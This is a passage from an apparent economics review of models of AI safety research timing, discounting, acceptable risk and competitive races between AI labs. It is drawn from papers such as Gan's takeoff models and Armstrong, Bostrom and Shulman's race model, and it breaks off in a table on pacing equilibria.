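A delay can also give people time to learn how dangerous a technology is, which is different from making it safer. Suppose a new model has a 20 percent chance of being the kind that causes a catastrophe when widely used. Research that builds protection might halve the chance of catastrophe to 10 percent, even if the lab releases the model without knowing which kind it is. A perfect test would leave the chance that the model is dangerous at 20 percent, but the lab could release the model only if it passed. Unlike protection, the test helps only if the lab is willing to hold back a model that fails.

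*Technology Speed Limits*, by Koh and Sanguanmoo, models a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology that may be beneficial or harmful, and cannot reverse what it has done. The firm learns by doing, as wider use reveals problems, and by waiting, as some side effects appear only with time. Its interests may differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a limit on how fast the firm can scale up, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives, gives society the best worst-case guarantee. Going slowly is valuable in this model because it keeps open the option of stopping. They classify Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) as a model in which society learns only by waiting.

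Koh and Sanguanmoo leave safety research out of their main model, but in the version where a harmful technology may become harmless, a speed limit provides protection as well as information. Gan's model focuses on safety research instead. The regulator knows how dangerous each AI model would be without protection, and is uncertain only about how much protection a month of research provides.

Bostrom includes both kinds of learning in a version of his model with safety tests. The risk of catastrophe at launch can take seven equally likely values, from 1 to 99 percent, and a system with a 20 percent risk has a 20 percent chance of failing each test. Before any test, the average risk is 50 percent. Passing one test would lower that estimate to about 20 percent and failing it would raise it to about 80 percent, although the system's actual risk would not change. The best policy in the model is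 to launch early after repeated passes and late after repeated failures. Bostrom notes that testing is useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decisions.

Test results may also add less to the stock of safety knowledge than protective methods do. A lab can apply a better training or monitoring method to its next model, but a passed test is mainly evidence about the model that passed. Better testing methods also carry over, as long as they still work on stronger models.

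## How does discounting change how much safety knowledge is built, and when?

Safety research requires giving up compute, money or consumption now and lowers the danger later, so a stock of safety knowledge is an investment. Like other investments, it is worth less to people who discount the future heavily. It is also worth less when the danger will soon be over or the decision-maker has less to lose.

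### What one more unit is worth

Suppose a lab adds 0.01 to its stock, S. In Gan's hazard equation, this removes about 1 percent of the hazard at every later date. The value of the addition in any one future month comes from four quantities:

1. The chance of a catastrophe in that month falls by 1 percent of the hazard.
2. Each catastrophe avoided saves everything that would have followed, whose value at that time is V.
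3. The saving counts only if civilisation survives until that month, so it has to be multiplied by the probability of surviving that long.
4. Someone deciding today gives a distant saving less weight, so it also has to be multiplied by a discount factor.

Adding up all future months, and dividing by 0.01, gives

value of a unit of S = sum over future dates of (discount factor × probability of surviving until then × hazard × V)

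For example, suppose a technology will be dangerous twice, in 10 years and in 20 years, with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe each time. A catastrophe on either date would destroy a future worth 100 years of consumption. A research programme finished today removes a tenth of the danger on both dates, or 1 percentage point each time. Without discounting, it saves 1 year of consumption on the first date and 0.9 on the second, since there is a 10 percent chance that nobody is left to save by then. With discounting, the programme is worth:

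| Case | Saved on the first date | Saved on the second date | Total | Safety compute worth buying, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate of 2 percent a year | 0.82 | 0.61 | 1.43 | 1 |
| Discount rate of 5 percent a year | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Danger ends after the first date | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Stake of 50 instead of 100 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

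The last column assumes that compute costs the same in every row and that learning rises with the square root of safety compute, as in Gan's rule. The optimal amount of safety compute is then proportional to the square of the value of knowledge, so a fall in that value causes a proportionally larger fall in safety compute.

The 5 percent row understates the effect of discounting because it keeps the stake at 100. If the future is an endless stream of equally good years, raising the discount rate from 2 to 5 percent also shrinks the stake to 40, and the programme is worth only about 0.4. Fading knowledge has a similar effect to discounting. If findings lose 3 percent of their value each year and the discount rate is 2 percent, the totals are almost the same as in the 5 percent row.

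Safety research is also worth less when there are other dangers it doesn't reduce. If a war had a 50% chance of ending civilisation between the two dates, the second saving would halve, and there would be less to lose on the first date too. Thorstad uses this mechanism in *High risk, low reward* to argue that reducing existential risk now is less valuable when the level of existential risk is high.

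For AI labs, the discount rate matters mostly through V. Over an 18-month takeoff, a rate of 3 percent a year lowers the weight of the final month by only about 4 percent, but it can greatly reduce the value of the centuries that might follow. Discounting by rival firms also affects whether they keep to an agreement to hold back.

Gan gives his regulator a simpler aim, to minimize the cumulative hazard, so he doesn't have to put a value on the future. The value of a unit of knowledge is then the hazard still ahead, which is A in his condition for a worthwhile pause.

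### Safety research late or early

In the growth models, much of the safety research comes late. The wealth effect makes each unit of safety knowledge worth more to people as they get richer.

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* reaches the opposite conclusion for an AI lab. It assumes the same 18-month takeoff as his other papers, and that the extra safety compute comes from customers while capability research keeps its usual half of the total. The regulator sets a service budget, which limits the total value of the services that customers lose. In the main case, the limit is 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth.

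A lab could spend this budget evenly by raising its safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent for the whole period, which would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Spending most of the same budget at the start would lower it to 51 percent. On this early schedule, the lab begins with more than a third of its compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent halfway through the capability range, around month 15. Neither schedule delays any capability. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the even schedule lowers it to 16 percent and the early one to 14.

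Customers lose less when the lab does safety research early. By the end of the takeoff, the lab has eight times as much compute and its models are ten times as good, so customers lose about 8.5 times as much as at the start when the lab moves a percentage point of compute from them to safety research. Safety knowledge also protects against less of the hazard the later it is gained, from nearly all of it for early knowledge to very little for knowledge gained in the last month. The best ratio of safety compute to customer compute therefore falls over time.

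This ratio describes shares of a growing total. The safety share falls from over a third to 5 percent in 15 months, but total compute grows more than fivefold in that time, so the amount of compute used for safety research falls only somewhat. If an auditor checked only the percentages, a lab following the rule would seem to be abandoning safety research.

### Three assumptions behind the disagreement

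Gan names three assumptions that separate his result from the growth models. They are not equally important.

**The budget gives a unit of lost service the same weight whenever customers lose it**, apart from a 3 percent annual discount. In the growth models, an extra unit matters less to people who are already rich. Gan measures services by the square root of the compute and quality that customers receive, which corresponds to a γ (the curvature of utility) of 0.5. With γ below 1, giving up 1 percent of consumption hurts more as people get richer. If γ is 1 or more, a given share of customer compute loses value as the lab grows. If γ is 1.5, as in Aschenbrenner's simulation, and the customer share is constant, the ratio of safety to customer compute rises by about 15 percent a month at first under Gan's formula, so this assumption alone can reverse the answer.

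The danger ends with the takeoff period, so the hazard still ahead shrinks to zero by month 18 and there is no reason to learn late. If the danger continued afterwards, the ratio would fall more slowly, but it would still fall if the safety yield were constant.

**Learning depends on the share of compute.** Under Gan's rule, a lab that spends a constant share of its compute on safety learns no faster as its compute grows, but the value of a customer's share rises. If the part of learning that needs compute rose with the square root of the amount of compute, compute growth would affect both sides of the ratio equally and cancel out. The ratio would then fall by 3 or 4 percent a month at the start of the scenario, instead of about 14.

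A safety yield that rises with capability also favours later research, but in the scenario it must more than triple over the takeoff for the ratio to rise at any date. A smaller increase in the yield might be enough if early knowledge also faded as models improved.

How much an additional AI service is worth depends partly on people's preferences. Customers who already have plenty of AI services may hardly notice losing some, as the growth models imply. But if the services are curing diseases by the end of the takeoff, taking compute from customers may hurt them more then than at the start, as in Gan's version.

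### When nobody knows the date

In all of these models, the planner knows when the danger will come, or at least how it changes as technology advances. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that, other things equal, work on existential risk is better done sooner, partly because nobody knows when each risk will arrive. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that the critical period begins, research that starts ten years from now has only about a 60 percent chance of being in time. He also expects more people to work on these risks later, and because extra work has diminishing returns, a researcher adds more while the field is small.

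Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, finds that the best timing also depends on the type of work. Work that sets the direction of a field or attracts more people to it has more time to produce benefits if it comes early. Work aimed at one particular system is better done when that system is close and researchers can see what work it requires.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a tool that calculates the best spending schedule for funders of safety research. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year on AI risk, and up to 35 percent in some cases. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3 percent.

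### Who gives up the compute

A lab can also take extra safety compute from capability research, which delays later models. Gan finds that a small increase in safety compute removes 25 percent more hazard if it comes from capability research instead of from customers, because the delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But customers also lose, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that the lab will free from capability research when the takeoff ends.

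The better source of compute for extra safety research depends on how much of the freed compute can go to customers. If customers will have more than 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after the takeoff, the extra safety compute should come from their service, because delaying the takeoff would hurt them too much. If they will have less, the lab should also slow capability research. Above a service budget of about 30 percent, slowing capability research does less harm regardless of how much of the freed compute can go to customers, because they have so little compute left that losing more would hurt them badly.

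The answer is sensitive to the share of compute that initially goes to research. Gan's model favours slowing capability research when that share is above 64 percent. He notes that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share may be below 64 percent.

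### How much risk is acceptable

The discount rate also affects how much danger is worth accepting for the benefits of AI, and therefore how much safety knowledge is needed before going ahead, though it makes no difference in the simplest model in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). In that model, the gain in consumption and the possible end of the world are both permanent and happen at the same time, so discounting scales the gain and the loss by the same factor. The acceptable risk depends instead on the curvature of utility, γ. If each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the best total risk to accept is 33 percent when γ is 1, but only 4 percent when γ is 2.

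In a second model, growth takes time, so the discount rate matters. AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, or makes consumption unlimited at once, but there is a one-time risk that it kills everyone. The effective discount rate combines impatience with the death rate, minus the birth rate. It is 2 percent in the baseline and 0.55 percent in a more patient society. Jones finds that people should accept one-time risks up to these limits:

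| γ | Growth of 10 percent, baseline | Unlimited consumption, baseline | Unlimited consumption, patient | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate, baseline | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate, patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30% | 91% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 27% | 91% |

With a γ of 2, people today already have six sevenths of the highest utility that any amount of consumption could give them, so unlimited consumption can add only the last seventh. Ordinary growth would eventually close that gap anyway, which at the baseline discount rate halves the gain from AI and makes the acceptable risk one fourteenth, or 7.1 percent. A patient society gives more weight to the later years, when ordinary growth would have caught up, so the gain is smaller and the acceptable risk falls to 3.1 percent.

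The prospect of longer lives reverses the effect of patience. Halving the death rate lowers the patient society's effective discount rate from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, which makes its future about eleven times as valuable. People would accept up to a 91 percent chance of extinction in exchange for the longer lives.

This result depends on a constant birth rate, with which fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones also considers a world with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, where doubling the length of lives would still justify an extinction risk as high as 50 percent. The limit is this high partly because a 10 percent chance of extinction counts as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, and assuming so would lower the limits.

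These limits translate into very different amounts of safety knowledge. Suppose AI that would raise growth to 10 percent a year carries a 40 percent risk today, and the only way to lower it is safety research at Gan's usual rate. A society with a γ of 2 would need a tenfold cut in the cumulative hazard before using it, which takes 27 months. With a γ close to 1, two months of research would be enough. (This ignores any danger during the wait, and it gives the earliest acceptable date, which may not be the best one.)

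### How much to spend on lowering it

A later paper turns the question around and asks how much people should pay to make AI safer, assuming that someone will build it. In the model of Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, people spend part of their income on safety for about ten years, and then the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. At the best level of spending,

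spending ÷ consumption = (responsiveness of the risk to spending) × (size of the risk) × (value of remaining life, in years of consumption)

The US government values an average American's life at about $10 million, or around 180 years of consumption. Jones assumes that the risk is 1 percent and that raising spending by 1 percent lowers it by at least 0.01 percent, a responsiveness of 0.01. Multiplying the responsiveness, the risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so spending should be at least 1.8 percent of GDP.

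His full model gives much higher figures. Half of the 1 percent risk is removable, and each full year's GDP spent would remove half of the removable risk that remains, so protection builds up as it does in Gan's hazard equation. If only people alive today count, the best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives a range from 5.9 percent of GDP, if only a fifth of the risk is removable, to 29.5 percent, if people also value a future generation as large as the present one.

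The discount rate affects optimal safety spending less than one might expect in Jones's model. Jones uses a rate of 1 percent a year. With the value of a life held at $10 million, optimal spending is 13.6 percent of GDP at a discount rate of 3 percent and 11.4 percent at 5 percent. Halving the risk has a larger effect, lowering optimal spending to 8.3 percent. If the danger is nearer, people should spend more each year but less in total, because they have less time to spend it. They should spend 16.9 percent of GDP a year if the danger is five years away and 10.2 percent if it is twenty years away.

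Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the risk drawn from 0 to 2 percent and wide ranges for the other uncertain quantities. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small or safety research does little to reduce it, for example when the risk is 0.1 percent with the other baseline assumptions unchanged.

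The high figures also depend on the assumption that money turns smoothly into protection. In the growth models, extra researchers duplicate each other's work, and new ones need training. A society that suddenly spent 16 percent of its GDP on AI safety would probably get much less protection for its money than the model implies, at least in the first few years.

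## Do competing labs use better safety knowledge to slow down or to speed up?

Better safety methods let a lab lower its risk or move faster. A lab with rivals has a stronger reason to choose speed, because a safer AI system that arrives second may earn much less. Economists first studied this choice in models where each competitor decides once and knowledge does not accumulate.

### Races without a stock

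The best-known of these models is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

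A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the losing teams, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, but when e is 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

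s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or 1 if this is above 1. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, each team chooses a safety of one half, so the probability of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. With two teams and an enmity of one half, the teams take every precaution and the race is safe.

More information usually makes this race more dangerous. If every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e. A leader with a close rival therefore cuts safety sharply, and with two teams and e at 1, the average risk rises from 50 to 67 percent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by each firm to give away part of its profits if it wins. If the firms pledge half and value the donation as much as their own profits, losing becomes half as bad, and the average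 risk falls from 67 to 42 percent.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replace the single safety choice with a budget that each firm divides between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks) sooner and making it safer. When more firms share the industry's resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

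When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose any firm's AGI has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which costs every firm 100, and success is worth 100 to the winner. The winner can expect 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, and a firm that loses to an equally careless rival can expect −60. All the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would rather win than lose. In an account by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Wioletta Dziuda, one of the paper's three authors, says firms race because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

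Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it lowers the risk only when there are fewer firms than the critical number. Cheaper safety also leaves each firm with more to spend, so it too might do more good when there are few firms. The comparison is loose, though, because cheaper safety also changes what a firm gains by moving a dollar from safety to speed.

Caution on one side may not help much either. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), players choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology before competing with it. If they settle on definite choices, they all choose the same level of restriction, even if some fear a catastrophe more than others.

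### What a lower safety tax does

Better safety knowledge can enter these one-shot races as a lower safety tax. In the first model, let each unit of safety cost t units of score, so that score = capability − t × s. The same argument as before gives

s = μ ÷ (t × e × n)

Halving t, the score a team gives up per unit of safety, doubles each team's safety s until s reaches 1. The total score given up for safety, t × s, does not change. Teams therefore use the whole improvement to become safer, and speed up only once they are completely safe.

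Robert Trager and four co-authors reached a much less reassuring result in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version of their model, describes a scenario in which researchers find an inexpensive way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet several years later the systems on the market are as risky as before. The reason is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk when an activity becomes safer. Drivers who wear seatbelts may also take more risk, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit. AI companies may go further because their rivals are taking more risk too.

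Competition can cancel the benefit of better safety knowledge, as a small example shows. Two firms each choose a level of performance. A firm's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance, and the winner's system causes a disaster with probability t × performance. When the firms perform equally, a firm that raises its performance by 1 percent raises its chance of winning by about half a percent. At a risk of one third, this also lowers its chance of avoiding disaster by about half a percent, so it has no reason to go further, whatever the value of t. If a breakthrough halves t, both firms double their performance, and the risk returns to one third.

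Firms put the saving into safety only when they can't buy more performance. Suppose nobody can build a system with more than four times today's performance. The first two halvings of t then have no effect on risk, the third lowers it to 17 percent, and the fourth lowers it to 8 percent. Modeling Cooperation concludes that small safety improvements help most when companies don't care about safety and are already at the performance limit. It adds that a breakthrough could raise total risk, but only under assumptions unlikely to hold in practice.

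The two models disagree because they differ in how much a team or firm gains from accepting an extra percentage point of risk. In the race between teams, the gain is t ÷ 100 units of score, so better safety knowledge reduces the benefit of cutting corners. In the example with two firms, going from a 33 to a 34 percent risk adds 3 percent to performance both before and after the breakthrough, so the temptation to cut corners doesn't change. Which model is closer to reality depends on whether AI companies can turn better safety methods into proportionally stronger products. *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum post that uses an AI lab as its running example, leaves open how large the effect is for AI.

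Jensen and colleagues study a case in between. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety, and its chance of winning is again its share of total performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are A × C^α × p^(−θ), where C is its safety compute and p is its performance. Better safety methods raise A. Unlike in the example above, compute costs money, so doubling performance is expensive.

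Take two identical developers who lose only the prize in a disaster, with θ at 1 and with safety and performance each growing as the square root of compute. Suppose that each has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, and that better methods double A. Solving the model gives:

| | Before | After, if spending stays the same | After, in the new equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spent on performance | 100 | 100 | 169 |
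| Compute spent on safety | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| Chance that a given developer causes a disaster | 30 percent | 18 percent | 22 percent |
| Chance of any disaster | 51 percent | 32 percent | 40 percent |

The developers' responses offset about two fifths of the gain. They spend more on performance because a safer race makes the prize more likely to survive and because each unit of performance now adds less danger. They also spend slightly less on safety, as each unit of that spending achieves more.

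The strength of the safety tax, θ, also determines whether cheaper compute makes developers safer. If a developer doubles its compute for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θ × β), where β measures how well performance scales with compute. With α and β at one half, the odds rise by 19 percent if θ is 0.5 and fall by 16 percent if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute makes identical developers less safe whenever θ is above α ÷ β. They checked this by solving the model for many parameter values but did not prove it.

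A very large subsidy to one developer has the opposite effect. Its rivals can no longer keep up, so it can worry less about performance and spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy may instead provoke the other developer into spending less on safety. Developers can also disagree about A. One that overestimates it thinks a little safety spending is enough, and so spends less than its actual knowledge justifies.

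### Three labs and one prize

The one-shot models have no dates, so a developer can't use time to learn. Gan puts the race into his takeoff model, where safety knowledge builds up month by month. Three labs each choose what share of their compute goes to capability research and keep it constant throughout the takeoff period. Each puts 5 percent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three, and each lab is responsible for a third of the industry's cumulative hazard. A lab's payoff is

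(chance of no catastrophe) × e^(−r × arrival date) × (B + Π × chance of winning the prize)

Here r is the discount rate, 0.25 percent a month. B is the value of the lab's business if it survives, and Π is the value of commercial leadership, which goes to one lab and is worth three times B. The chance of winning depends on the labs' arrival dates, T:

chance of winning = e^(−κ × own T) ÷ (sum of e^(−κ × T) over all labs)

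Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. With κ at 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies those odds by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time.

Let V be the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove if every lab slowed down. At the pace of the full-speed scenario, V is 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month, and such a delay would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. To find the speed that N racing labs choose, consider one lab that arrives a month sooner while the others keep their dates:

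1. It adds V ÷ N to the industry's hazard, because it is responsible for only one Nth of it. This lowers its payoff by a fraction V ÷ N.
2. It gets everything a month sooner, which raises its payoff by r.
3. Its chance of winning rises by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N), which is 1.7 percentage points for three labs. The prize is worth 3B and the lab's expected stake is B + 3B ÷ 3 = 2B, so this raises its payoff by 2.5 percent. In general the gain is κ × (N − 1) × π ÷ N, where π is the prize's share of the labs' total value, here one half.

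In equilibrium the loss equals the gains. Multiplying by N gives

V = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

In the baseline this is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. If one rule set the same speed for all the labs to maximize their joint payoff, going faster would not change who wins, and the labs would take the whole hazard into account. They would slow down until V = r, which is 0.25 percent a month. The labs together would therefore gain twenty times what they lose from a month of delay that removes 5 percent of the hazard, but a racing lab would not choose to wait.

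Removing each force separately shows how they work together:

| What the labs face | Value of V at which they stop slowing down | Compute in capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The race | 8.3 percent | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| The prize, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 percent | 3.1 percent | 37 months | 33 percent |
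| No reward for arriving first | 0.75 percent | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| A common rule | 0.25 percent | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule, but removing it after the labs count all the hazard they add closes only 39 percent. The two forces multiply each other because a lab that ignores two thirds of the damage gives every gain from speed three times as much weight relative to the damage it does count.

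Gan sets κ at whatever value makes the labs choose the 50 percent research share, so the model doesn't independently confirm that competition is this strong. Most of the 8.3 percent follows from that choice of κ. If κ were half as large, labs would put 8 percent of their compute into research and the risk would be 49 percent. If it were twice as large, they would put in 95 percent, the most they can, and the risk would be 81 percent. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent instead of 75, racing labs would stop at a V of only 1.7 percent, and on average the uncounted hazard would explain more of the gap than the prize would.

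Labs race harder when there are more of them, as in the model with a shared budget. Two labs would put 11 percent of their compute into research, and four would put in 95 percent. Restraint by one lab has a limited effect. If one of three labs cuts its research share to the level set by the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. That fall is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

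### How racing labs use better safety research

The right-hand side of the equilibrium condition, the reward for being ahead, depends on the discount rate, the number of labs and the prize, but not on safety knowledge. Better safety research changes only V, the hazard that a month of delay removes. If V falls below 8.3 percent at the current speed, the labs speed up until it is back at 8.3 percent.

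Gan varies the safety yield while keeping the contest and the underlying danger the same:

| Safety yield, relative to the baseline | Risk if labs kept research at 50 percent | Research share that racing labs choose | Risk in the race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86 percent | 95 percent | 89 percent | 7.4 percent |
| 1 | 75 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent | 5.8 percent |
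| 1.25 | 63 percent | 61 percent | 66 percent | 4.9 percent |
| 1.5 | 51 percent | 78 percent | 59 percent | 4.3 percent |
| 2 | 32 percent | 95 percent | 44 percent | 3.5 percent |

At the higher yields, the labs race faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. They still end up safer, so better safety research is worth having. Some of the extra speed would be sensible even without a race. Labs under a common rule also speed up when the yield rises, because a safer technology is worth having sooner, but they start so slowly that the risk stays low.

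More safety effort has a similar effect. If every lab had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety research instead of 5, each would learn 1.6 times as fast. Interpolating in the table, the risk would fall to about 46 percent if other research stayed at 50 percent of compute. But racing labs raise other research to 75 percent, leaving no compute for customers, and the risk is 53.6 percent. Under a common rule, the same safety share would give a risk of 4.1 percent.

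In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six AI and chip companies agreed in September 2026 to internal safety controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because a lab still gains as much by arriving early. Audits could lower the risk by making labs do more or better safety research, but labs would offset part of the improvement. The model does not measure how well the audits would work.

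### Why the value of delay rises and then falls

Labs in the table also race faster when the yield is below the baseline, because V is small both when safety research achieves very little and when it achieves a great deal. If a month of research adds no knowledge, delay only prolongs exposure to dangerous models, so V is negative. If research is extremely productive, labs have already removed most of the danger by the time they reach it, so another month of research removes little more.

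Suppose, for simplicity, that all the danger comes from one step, with a cumulative hazard of 3 if nobody has learned anything. At a yield of σ a month, the hazard left after T months is 3 × e^(−σT), and one more month of research removes about σ times that:

| Safety yield (σ) | Hazard left if the step is in month 12 | Removed by one more month | Removed by one more month if the step is in month 36 |
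|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 2.36 | 0.047 | 0.029 |
| 4 percent | 1.86 | 0.074 | 0.028 |
| 8 percent | 1.15 | 0.092 | 0.013 |
| 16 percent | 0.44 | 0.070 | 0.002 |

The value of waiting is highest when σ is 1 ÷ T, which is about 8 percent for the early step and 3 percent for the late one. Above that point, better research makes waiting less valuable. A slow lab reaches the point at a lower σ because it has had more time to learn. This fits the full model, where the baseline yield at the racing pace is close to the peak of V, and a yield 10 percent higher lowers V by only 2 percent. At the slow pace of the common rule, the same improvement lowers V by a third.

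A race among labs that know little about safety could therefore slow down as their safety research becomes more productive, then speed up again as it improves further. Gan's results don't cover the whole path, though. If safety research added no knowledge, no lab would slow down, but at half the baseline yield Gan finds no equilibrium in which all labs choose the same research share.

### One speed for the whole race

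These comparisons are between separate races with different yields. They don't show how the pressure changes within one race as the stock of safety knowledge grows, because each lab chooses its research share only once, at the start. A lab can't hold back while it is still learning how to handle dangerous models, or change its speed when a rival pulls ahead.

The restriction probably matters, because the benefit of waiting varies a great deal over the takeoff period. In the single-lab version of the scenario, a one-month pause lowers cumulative hazard by 0.117 at the start but raises it by 0.126 in month 17. A racing lab would accept a month's delay only if it lowered cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, so it would wait at the start and refuse near the end, as it approached the most dangerous models. By a rough calculation, each lab would pause for about four months at the start if it could,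 even with no agreement, and so would race less early on than the model implies. If all three paused this long and then kept to the 50 percent research share, the probability of catastrophe would be about 63 percent instead of 75.

Gan's model also restricts labs by fixing their safety share at 5 percent. The labs' payoff puts no value on serving customers, so labs that were free to choose would move the customers' compute into safety research. Fixing the share avoids this unrealistic outcome, but it also prevents labs from responding to better methods by doing less safety research, which the developers in Jensen and colleagues' model do.

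## When does advancing safety let rivals slow down together?

If rivals can change their speed during the race, each may prefer to hold back, as long as waiting makes the technology safer and the others wait too.

### Waiting to understand a technology

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that race to use a dangerous technology, such as a military AI system. Each state's technical knowledge grows over time, partly by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up. In every period, a state either waits or uses the technology, in which case it can choose the most capable version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better. More capability raises a state's chance of winning, but also the chance of a disaster, which would hurt both sides.

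In a simplified example, a state can use the technology today with a 30 percent risk of disaster, or wait a year and lower the risk to 10 percent. During that year, its rival may go first with its own version, which also carries a 30 percent risk. As in the race between teams, a safe win is worth 1, a safe win by the rival 1 − e, and a disaster 0, where e is enmity. If e is 1, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival goes first is below 22 percent. If e is one half, the limit is 36 percent. If e is 0, the state should wait however likely the rival is to go first, but with any enmity, its willingness to wait depends on what it expects the rival to do.

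Stafford and his co-authors find that the laggard's behaviour depends on enmity and on how far behind it is. If enmity is moderate, or if the laggard has little chance of winning even by taking risks, it doesn't use a risky version of the technology unless it catches up, so the race is safer while one state is clearly ahead. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close, the laggard uses a risky version to try to win, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. A state may also use the technology early to stop a reckless rival from going first.

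While states are holding back from the riskiest versions of a technology, a safety improvement can fail to reduce risk or even increase it, because states may respond by using a more capable version (risk compensation). Once the technology is safe enough that states use the most capable version, further improvements always lower the risk. Very hostile states reach this point sooner, because they will use that version at a lower level of safety.

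### A safe level that keeps rising

Fudenberg and Koh study a race without a finish line. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for AI companies to pace the frontier, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms that care only about profit would do this without government intervention.

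Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safe level of capability rises at a constant speed g, which is below 1. The firms risk a disaster only when the more advanced firm's capability is above the safe level. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, a firm's profit is

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

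where α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so profits grow at the rate α − β when both firms go at full speed. They also assume that the discount rate, r, is larger than α − β, so that the total value of future profits is finite.

They call speed 1 racing, even in cases where both firms would be happy with it, and compare two strategies:

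- **Racing** means going at speed 1 in every situation.
- **Pacing** depends on where the firms are. Two equally advanced firms race up to the safe level and then advance with it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it catches up, and if they are far above it, they race. A firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader does whatever is most profitable given that its rival is racing. This often means waiting for it.

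The equilibria here must hold in every situation, and the strategies can depend only on the present capabilities and the safe level.

### Comparing hazard with lost growth

The easiest case is a hazard that jumps to a constant λ above the safe level. Suppose that the firms start level with each other and at the safe level. The value of each firm's future, per unit of its current profit, is

both pace: 1 ÷ (r − g × (α − β))

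both race: 1 ÷ (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing slows the growth of profits and removes the hazard. Racing is better for both firms if λ is less than (1 − g) × (α − β), the growth they would lose by pacing. Whatever its rival does, each firm can guarantee itself at least the value of racing by going at full speed, so permanent pacing is impossible when racing is better for both.

The calculation changes for a leader whose rival races regardless. If the leader paces, its profit grows at g × α − β instead of α − β, so it loses (1 − g) × α of growth. If λ is larger than this, the leader prefers to pace anyway. This gives three regions:

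| Hazard | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
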